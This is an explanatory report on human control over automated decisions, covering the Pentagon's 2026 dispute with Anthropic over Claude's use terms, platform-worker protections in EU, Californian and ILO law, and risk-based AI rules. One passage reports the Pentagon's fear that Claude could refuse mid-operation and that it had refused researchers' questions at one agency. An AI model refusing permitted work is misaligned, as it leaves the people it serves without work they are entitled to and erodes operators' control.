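Leaving the limits on autonomous weapons to commanders and the law raises the question of whether the companies that supply the software may set limits too. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disagreed over this in early 2026. The Pentagon was using Claude on its classified networks under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth ordered his department to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

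Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. In a public statement that day, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. Christof Heyns's objection, by contrast, did not depend on machines making mistakes. Anthropic wanted people to make the final decision to use force, but its stated reasons might no longer apply if the technology and safeguards improved. Its objection to mass domestic surveillance was more fundamental, because Amodei called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values.

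Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote the same day that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

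In court the government also gave a practical reason, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon feared that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

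The Pentagon's worry about control is serious. A commander who plans an attack around software needs to know that it will do what she orders. If it refuses because of how a company trained it, the company has taken some of her authority without taking responsibility for the battle. Voters can remove a government but not the board of an AI company. But Anthropic knows better than its customers how its models fail, and a manufacturer has good reason not to sell its product for a use it believes is unsafe, even a legal one.

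The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, and OpenAI did make its own deal within hours. Hegseth went further and on 3 March formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let him bar the Pentagon's contractors from using its products in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged both designations:

- On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, she found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking that it would sabotage its model.
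- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the law in question, unlike the one in California, does not require a supplier to have hostile intentions, and that the Pentagon's fear of refusals was reasonable.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, warning that AI developers would hesitate to build in safeguards that the Pentagon might dislike (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. The court had not yet decided two days later, when Morse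 (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that he expected it to grant one.

The rulings concern procurement and free speech, and they do not settle whether a fully autonomous weapon would be lawful or whether Claude could run one safely. No American law specifically requires a person to approve each strike. Under a contract for "any lawful use," the limits on autonomy beyond the general law of war therefore come mostly from the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

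### Each state as its own judge

The main objection to leaving control to commanders and existing law is that the government that wants to use a weapon also decides whether people control it well enough. If each state decides what form control takes, Russia can choose a very weak form and call it control, and other governments can object only after an attack that breaks the law in some other way.

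Defenders reply that militaries have strong checks of their own. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) notes that this is a legal duty for many states. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. A review can block a dangerous weapon before soldiers receive it, or allow its use only at sea or only against vehicles. Commanders also have a selfish reason to want predictable weapons, since a drone that misidentifies targets may attack their own troops. Soldiers who ignore the limits on a weapon can face a court martial.

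These checks are real, but outsiders can rarely see how well they work. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its reviews, so other governments cannot tell a careful review from a formality. Modern AI may also be hard to review. In July 2026 government lawyers argued in the Anthropic case that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. They were defending the exclusion of one supplier, but if they were right, the Pentagon would have the same difficulty reviewing a weapon that ran on another supplier's model.

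Governments can also speed up their reviews. In September Hegseth ordered officials to complete legal reviews of anti-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the risks of delay alongside those of using the weapons. That may be sensible for equipment that shoots at drones, especially when another part of the military has already tested it. The same deadline would be much more worrying for a weapon that selects people as targets, and only the Pentagon's judgement would prevent it from setting one.

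Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed ten officials about the principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in 2021. Each official was responsible for one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

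Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools as well as systems that identify targets. The principles are also only guidance, while the directive is binding. Still, the findings weaken the claim that a military's internal standards can replace outside ones, because the officials were describing standards the Pentagon had written for itself. The survey also reflects somewhat well on the Pentagon, since an independent body could ask these questions and publish the answers. A comparable report on Russian weapons is hard to imagine, yet Russia would have the same freedom to choose its own form of control.

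Discipline has a different limit because it works only down the chain of command. Commanders can punish an operator who sends a drone outside its authorised area, but not a government that authorises too large an area.

If a treaty banned weapons that target people, outsiders could use a captured drone or a leaked manual to show that a state had broken it. That is harder under a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the same evidence would show only that the state had a different idea of what was appropriate. A treaty would not remove the problem of self-judgement, since governments would still inspect their own weapons unless they agreed to let others do it.

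## The case for a human decision about a person's job

Employers mostly judge for themselves whether people have enough control over their software, as governments do with their weapons. Trade unions, organisations of platform workers (people who get their work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo) and the European Union's legislators do not accept this when someone could lose a job. They want a person to make the decision, give the worker reasons and listen to the reply. The laws they have won still allow software to assign deliveries, set fares and flag suspicious trips.

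### What the worker stands to lose

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) points out that platform workers can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their accounts. Many have little to fall back on. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A courier on that income cannot wait a month for the company to admit a mistake. This is the main reason to involve a person before the decision takes effect, not only on appeal.

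The company also holds nearly all the evidence. It has the location records, the customer ratings and whatever score the software produced, while the worker has her memory and perhaps some screenshots. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the EU's Platform Work Directive, states in its preamble that platform workers often do not know the reasons for automated decisions and cannot discuss them with anyone. A worker accused of fraud will find it hard to rebut the accusation if she does not know which trips it concerns.

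Software can record everything it was designed to record and still miss facts that matter. Suppose a courier's phone stays in one place for forty minutes during a delivery, and the software classes this as theft or idling when he had stopped to help a cyclist hit by a car. Nobody designed the system to record that, so he needs someone who can hear his explanation, check it and decide that the usual rule should not apply. A right to be heard was part of labour law long before apps existed. The International Labour Organization's 1982 convention on dismissal requires employers to let workers defend themselves before dismissing them over conduct or performance, unless the employer cannot reasonably be expected to do so.

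A language model can now read the courier's message and ask which hospital the cyclist went to, so understanding an unexpected story no longer separates people from machines as clearly as it did. But the courier also needs someone who has the authority to make an exception and who can be called to explain a refusal to a tribunal. A company could give a chatbot that authority, but it could not make the chatbot answerable for how it used it.

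### Whether people find human decisions fairer

Experiments support part of this case. In 2018 the researcher Min Kyung Lee asked participants to read about a workplace decision attributed to either a manager or an algorithm. Participants found the two about equally fair when assigning tasks or scheduling shifts, but when the decision was about hiring someone or evaluating their work, they found the algorithm less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about it. Many thought an algorithm lacked the intuition to judge a person.

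David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found something similar in 2020 in experiments on personnel decisions. Participants thought algorithms reduced people to numbers and ignored context, so they saw the decisions as less fair, even though an algorithm might remove human bias.

The preference can disappear, or reverse, when the task is routine. In a field experiment that Bing Bai and colleagues published in 2022, workers in an Alibaba warehouse received lists of goods to collect from either a machine or a human distributor. Those who got their lists from the machine thought the process was fairer and were more than 15% more productive. Unlike a machine, a human distributor can give the easier lists to friends. Christopher Starke and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2022 and found that how fair people consider algorithmic decisions depends heavily on the context.

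Most of these participants were judging hypothetical decisions, or at least were not losing a job. People also tend to call a procedure fair when it favours them. Ruotong Wang and colleagues found in 2020 that participants rated an algorithm as much fairer when it decided in their favour. A driver who has just lost his account is therefore unlikely to think the process fair, whether a person or an algorithm ran it.

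Using perceived fairness as the goal is also risky. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target and let some of them comment on it only after it was final. Those students still found the procedure fairer than did students who had no chance to speak. A company could exploit this by letting drivers talk to a sympathetic person who has no power to reopen their accounts. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people want a hearing than that a hearing protects them.

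### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law restricted automated decisions before legislators turned to platform work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly has such effects, and so does losing an account that someone depends on for income.

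The right has three exceptions. A company may use a solely automated decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It can offer these safeguards after the decision takes effect. A ride-hailing company could argue that it needs automatic fraud checks to perform its contracts with tens of thousands of drivers, let software close a driver's account on Monday, and offer the driver a human reviewer on Thursday. But data protection regulators interpret the exceptions narrowly. They do not regard automation as necessary if a less intrusive method would work, and they doubt that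 workers can freely consent to something their employer wants.

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company can argue that it no longer applies once a person is part of the process. In guidelines completed in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

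That test covers every condition of meaningful control except time. It is weak in practice because only the company knows what its reviewers do, so a worker who suspects that the review was a token gesture has to go to court to find out.

### The drivers against Uber and Ola

Several drivers from Britain and Portugal challenged Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. The App Drivers and Couriers Union supported them, as did Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Nobody at Uber had heard their side before the company closed the accounts, and its messages accused them only in general terms.

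Uber replied that its software only detected signs of fraud. It said that members of a specialist risk team then examined these signs under an internal protocol, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed that two reviewers had made a human decision by agreeing with Uber's computer. The reviewers worked remotely, in an office in Kraków, and had not spoken to the drivers. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, or that they had made a real difference to the outcome, so the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

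On the same day, the court ruled on related claims for data, including one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola used a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile for each driver when deciding who got work. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used them, and ordered Uber to explain how its software allocated trips and set fares. It rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding this information. By October 2023, Uber had incurred penalties of €584,000 for failing to comply fully in the case about closed accounts.

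The judgment makes the guidelines' test usable because the court expected the company to prove what its reviewers do. Otherwise, drivers would have to describe what happens in an office they have never seen. But the court was assessing what Uber had proved, and Uber maintained that its human review was meaningful. Another company might satisfy a court with fuller notes and training certificates while its reviewers still accept nearly every flag. The court also did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. They won information and a finding about how Uber had treated them, but not reinstatement.

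### The right to an explanation

A driver can make good use of a hearing only if he knows the case he has to answer. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what companies must tell people about automated decisions. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough, and she wanted to know why.

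The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula, which she could not understand, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

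For the courier, such an explanation might be that the software flagged him because he stood still for forty minutes, and would not have flagged him after fifteen. He could then tell the company which hospital he was at. But this GDPR right applies to solely automated decisions. If a company adds a real human reviewer, the worker could get a better decision but may no longer be owed the same explanation.

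### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive closes that gap for platform workers and goes further than the GDPR in several other ways. It covers companies that organise people's work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor or make decisions about them. Its rules on algorithmic management protect the self-employed as well as employees. It does not cover ordinary warehouses or offices, though the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of much of the management software used there.

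Article 7 bans some uses of data even when a human oversees them. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to collect data about workers when they are not working or offering to work. They also may not use them to predict whether someone will join a union or take part in collective bargaining, or to infer things such as ethnicity, migration status, disability or political opinions. They may check that a driver's face matches his own photograph, but may not identify him by searching a database of faces. The bans apply from the start of recruitment, and a worker's consent does not lift them, because someone who needs the work is rarely free to refuse.

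Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. It contains none of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a platform cannot let software close an account and only offer human review afterwards. According to the preamble, restricting an account includes any limit on someone's ability to work through it, such as less access to assignments. Courts may have to decide how few jobs software can offer a courier before this counts as a restriction.

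Software may still make other decisions, such as which driver gets a trip and what it pays, but Article 11 lets workers question them. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. For the most serious decisions, including a refusal to pay for completed work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Article 11 does not cover self-employed people who count as business users under an older EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own procedures.

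Article 9 requires platforms to disclose any monitoring of workers that Article 7 does not ban. By each worker's first working day, platforms must tell the worker what they monitor and why, which decisions their systems take or support, and the main factors in those decisions and how much each one counts. They must also state the grounds on which they close accounts. Workers' representatives must get more detailed information before a system comes into use. Article 8 requires platforms to seek workers' views when they assess the risks of processing workers' data.

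Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the systems, to give them the authority to override automated decisions, and not to punish them for using it. The protection from punishment matters because a manager may regard a reviewer who reopens many accounts as slow or soft on fraud. Every two years, platforms must also evaluate how the automated decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

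The directive does not define what it means for a human being to "take" a decision. Uber's risk team took decisions in the formal sense, so national courts will probably have to borrow the regulators' test and ask what the person knew and could change. Article 21 gives the courts better tools than the Amsterdam drivers had at the start, because it lets them order platforms to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. The maximum fine for infringing Articles 7 to 11 is the same as the GDPR's, €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

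### Who met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. According to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reported that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. According to Human Rights Watch, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft in late November.

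These delays matter because a worker generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until the government has put it into national law. A driver in Berlin still has Article 22 of the GDPR, with its exceptions, but does not yet have the right to have a human make decisions about his account. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court can fine them. Germany had to pay €34 million for being late with an earlier directive on whistle-blowers.

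Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute was not very surprised by the delays, especially in countries with recent or approaching elections. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that she was more worried about the Czech Republic, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the directive as a pretext to reduce protection in other sectors. Article 26 prohibits governments from using the directive to justify lowering the general protection platform workers already have, but that may not help employees in other sectors.

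### California's law against firing by software alone

Automated management is also common outside the platform economy. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90% of American managers said they had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. In September 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, to regulate these tools in almost all decisions about workers, from hiring to scheduling. It would have covered independent contractors as well as employees. Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) reports that employers would have had to announce many of the tools 30 days before using them.

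Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He shared the concern about harm to workers but called the restrictions "overly broad" and objected that firms would have to send notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought a limit on using customer ratings could stop employers from rewarding good work, and he wanted to see first how the state's new privacy regulations worked (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

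Newsom signed a narrower version on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result. If the person cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. If her file shows she was on legally protected leave, the employer cannot use the report to dismiss her.

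The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result, and it must name someone she can contact. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. If the authorities bring a case and show that the employer used software in the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the software.

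This law is weaker than the European directive in important respects. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement that the reviewer investigate independently, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The reviewer does not have to speak to the employee and may corroborate a result using the same data the software used, which could repeat the software's mistake. Legislators also removed a clause that would have let workers sue, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

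National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law also does not define "primarily". An employer could claim that software was only one consideration among several and so avoid the duty to corroborate.

The final version also covers only employees. In 2020, California voters passed a measure that treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors. It gives them an appeals process if a company ends their contract, but no right to a human decision. If software closes a ride-hailing driver's account, the driver is therefore better protected in Estonia than in California.

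### The international convention

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted the first treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Governments vote in the ILO alongside representatives of employers and workers. Convention No. 193 requires platforms to disclose automated decision-making and offer human review of decisions, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). The convention also gives workers some protection when a platform dismisses or deactivates them, whether or not they are employees, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* (2026).

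A right to human review is weaker than the European rule, because a platform could let software close an account and have a person review the decision afterwards. The convention also leaves out the EU's legal presumption that platforms employ the workers they direct and control. Roberto Suárez Santos, head of the International Organisation of Employers, welcomed the freedom this gives each country to decide who is an employee, according to Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders*.

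The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and the ILO cannot enforce it directly. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained. Still, the size of the vote in favor shows that demand for some human review is no longer limited to Europe.

### What employers object to

Much of the business opposition to the European directive is about who counts as an employee. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, Littler, a law firm that represents employers, warns mainly of a wave of claims from workers who say platforms have misclassified them. But employers also object to requiring a human decision.

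One objection to requiring human review is the cost. If software flags 300 accounts a day and each takes an hour to examine properly, a company needs about forty full-time reviewers. A small platform may struggle with even a handful of cases. Supporters reply that the duty covers only the few decisions that threaten someone's livelihood, not the thousands of assignments and prices that software sets every hour. Without a reviewer, a wrongly flagged courier bears the loss instead. The expense of reviews also gives a company a reason to improve software that flags too many people.

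Fraud is a more difficult objection. Some drivers and couriers rent their accounts to minors or to people who have no right to work, and EU legislators consider reliable identity checks essential. A passenger may be about to get into a car with a stranger using someone else's account. The company wants to lock that account at once, but Article 10(5) requires a person to make even the decision to suspend it. A large platform can keep someone on duty at night to do this in a few minutes and leave the full review until morning. A smaller one may have to choose between breaking the rule and leaving a dangerous account open. It would have been sensible to let software impose a very short suspension in an emergency, if the company paid workers for time lost to false alarms.

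Identity checks also show why a person should review a case quickly. In 2021, Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, after its facial recognition checks failed to match his selfies to his account. A person comparing the photographs might have seen the mistake in seconds. Manjang brought a discrimination claim, which Uber settled in 2024.

Companies also argue that detailed reasons help fraudsters avoid detection. This justifies keeping parts of a detection method confidential, such as the exact number of cancellations that raises a flag, but not hiding which trips the worker has to explain. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets offers a way to handle less clear cases.

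Employers can also argue that software is more consistent. It applies the same rule to every driver at any hour, while two managers may treat the same facts differently, perhaps because one dislikes the driver's accent. A company can test a rule on thousands of past cases before using it. Supporters of human decisions answer that applying one rule to everyone is fair only if the cases are alike. The rule gives the same result for the courier who stopped for the cyclist and the courier who stole the meal. A company can keep most of the consistency by giving reviewers the software's evidence in a standard form and making them record their reasons when they overrule it.

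But those records might show that reviewers who overrule the software are usually wrong. Unions could still insist on a human decision, because the worker is owed someone who will answer for it. If honest drivers lose their accounts through reviewers' mistakes, however, some might prefer the more accurate software, with a quick appeal to a person who can correct its errors.

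## The case for matching control to risk

The company that closes a courier's account also uses software to plan her route, sort its email and send receipts to customers. Hardly anyone thinks a person should approve each of those steps. Supporters of the fourth position want people to have the most control over decisions that could do serious and lasting harm, and would let machines make the rest with lighter checks. The European Union's AI Act and Canada's rules for its federal departments follow this approach. The EDPS (2026), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe oversight processes" for high-risk processing and accepts that lower-risk uses may justify lighter oversight.

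### Why attention should go to the worst mistakes

The best argument for matching control to risk is that human attention is scarce. Suppose twenty caseworkers in a benefits office have a total of 140 working hours each day, and the office's software handles 10,000 changes of address and 40 withdrawals of benefits in that time. If the caseworkers check everything, each case gets about 50 seconds. If they check only the withdrawals, each one gets three and a half hours, enough to read the file and phone the claimant. A rule that a person must check everything would therefore give less protection to the people who could lose their income.

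To decide which cases deserve those hours, the office has to consider how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person affected could contest it. Severity is the most obvious criterion but can mislead by itself. If a bank moves €5,000 into the wrong one of a customer's accounts, the mistake is large, but the customer can see it and the bank can undo it in minutes. If hiring software overlooks an applicant's degree because of an odd file format, she may lose less money but never learn why nobody called, and so be unable to contest the mistake.

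Whether a decision can be reversed also depends on whose position one considers. A benefits office can restore a payment in its database in a second, but by then the claimant may have lost her home.

### The AI Act's classes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the AI Act, sorts AI mainly by what people use it for:

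- Some uses are illegal whatever oversight a company offers. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and police may not use it to predict that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone.
- High-risk uses are legal, but developers must test the systems, keep records and make human oversight possible.
- For some other systems, such as chatbots and programs that make deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
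- Everything else, including spam filters, carries no oversight duty.

Most of the high-risk list concerns people who depend on the result. At work, it includes software that filters job applications, rates workers, or helps decide on promotions and dismissals. Software that assigns tasks counts only if it does so based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. The list also includes credit scoring, decisions to grant or withdraw public benefits, tools police use to assess evidence or the risk of reoffending, assessments of asylum and visa applications, and software that helps judges research or apply the law. Before the European Commission adds a use, it must consider how many people the system could harm and how badly, whether they can avoid it, and how easily someone could correct the result.

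A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A program that finds duplicate job applications would probably qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, because the exemption never covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate traits such as a person's reliability or performance at work. Developers make this assessment themselves and must document it. They have an interest in finding their own products exempt, and a regulator may not examine their reasoning until something has gone wrong.

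### What oversight means in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace.

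Neither article requires a person to make or approve each decision. Under the AI Act, a bank could let software refuse loans while an employee monitors the refusal rates and intervenes when they look wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR may separately restrict that arrangement, and the Platform Work Directive is stricter about the decisions it covers. The AI Act also sets no minimum time for considering a case, so an overseer with full power to override the software could still have to review two hundred cases an hour.

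The Act requires more when software identifies someone in a database by their face or other physical features. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them missed one false match in ten and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred, but a strong resemblance may fool both. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, although their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

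The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and migration. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Until the duties apply, an applicant rejected by software must rely mostly on data protection and employment law.

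The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, although few uses are more dangerous. They are exempt because EU countries keep responsibility for their own national security and legislators considered international law a more suitable framework for weapons. The Act therefore does not cover an armed drone, but it would cover a facial recognition system built for an army if the police began to use it.

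### Canada's points system

Canada scores each system instead of relying on a list of uses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes or supports federal departments' administrative decisions about people and businesses. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the directive to hiring and performance management within government.

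The directive has four levels. Decisions at Level I have little or no impact, and their effects are usually brief and reversible. Effects are moderate at Level II, hard to reverse at Level III, and irreversible at Level IV. Under the directive's 2023 text, software could make decisions at the first two levels without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person had to take part at set points and make the final decision. The government revised the directive in June 2025, but the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

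The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and Level III begins just above half of the maximum. Questions about the decision and its impact account for 60 points, or about 36%. A system could therefore score the maximum for harm and still reach only Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. This is unlikely, because a system that harmful would usually also score points for using sensitive data.

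Other features of the scoring are more worrying. A department that scores well enough on its safeguards has its risk score cut by 15%, which would reduce a score of 58% to about 49% and remove the need for a person to make the final decision. The instructions also tell officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so a system can look safer because officials do not know how it works.

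### The American and British rules

In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as someone's rights, safety, employment or access to benefits. Some uses count as high-impact unless an official documents why they should not. These include decisions about benefits and about hiring, disciplining, dismissing or reassigning federal employees.

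Agencies outside the intelligence services must test high-impact systems before using them, train the operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had a year to document that they were doing this, and must stop using any system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

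According to the memorandum, greater danger does not always call for human approval. Its example is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for a person's approval would be impractical. People still have to decide beforehand when the mechanism should act, and answer for it afterwards.

The United Kingdom has moved in the opposite direction from the EU. Its own copy of Article 22 of the GDPR restricted solely automated decisions with significant effects. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this on 5 February 2026 with a general permission to make such decisions. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information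 about health or ethnicity.

A British lender can therefore let software refuse a loan and involve a person only if the applicant objects. Data protection law also lets an employer dismiss someone this way, though employment law may still require a fair procedure. The data protection rules depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved, and ministers can define meaningful involvement further in regulations that Parliament must approve. The ICO (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, reported evidence that organisations apply that test inconsistently.

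In an example from the law firm Ropes & Gray, a recruitment tool scores 500 CVs overnight and recommends ten candidates, and the hiring manager glances at the list and invites them all. If that glance counts as meaningful involvement, the special rights in British and EU data protection law do not apply. It is hard to see how the glance could count for the 490 people whose CVs the manager never opened. Under the AI Act the tool is high-risk in either case, and an American agency cannot avoid the high-impact category merely by adding a reviewer. The AI Act and the American memorandum have the better rule, because they give organisations no reason to add a reviewer who does nothing.

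The American definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, and the AI Act's definition is similar, but Canada's directive includes such software. A claimant who loses her benefits because of a badly written formula is no better off than one who loses them because of machine learning, so an approach based on risk should cover both.

The table compares what the four sets of rules require for common uses. The Canadian and American rules apply only to federal bodies. The EU column shows the AI Act's duties once they apply, and the British safeguards cover solely automated decisions with significant effects.

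| Use | EU AI Act | Canada | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No oversight duty | Normally outside the directive | Normally not high-impact | No special safeguards |
| Route planning | No oversight duty | Normally outside the directive | Ordinary map navigation is exempt | No special safeguards |
| Shift allocation | Oversight if it uses behaviour or personal traits | A person decides at Levels III and IV | Oversight and review if it sets employment terms or reassigns staff | Safeguards if the effect is significant |
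| Hiring | Oversight | A person decides at Levels III and IV | Oversight and review | Safeguards |
| Consumer credit | Oversight | Private lenders are outside the directive | Oversight and review for federal loans only | Safeguards |
| Dismissal | Oversight | A person decides at Levels III and IV | Oversight and review | Safeguards |
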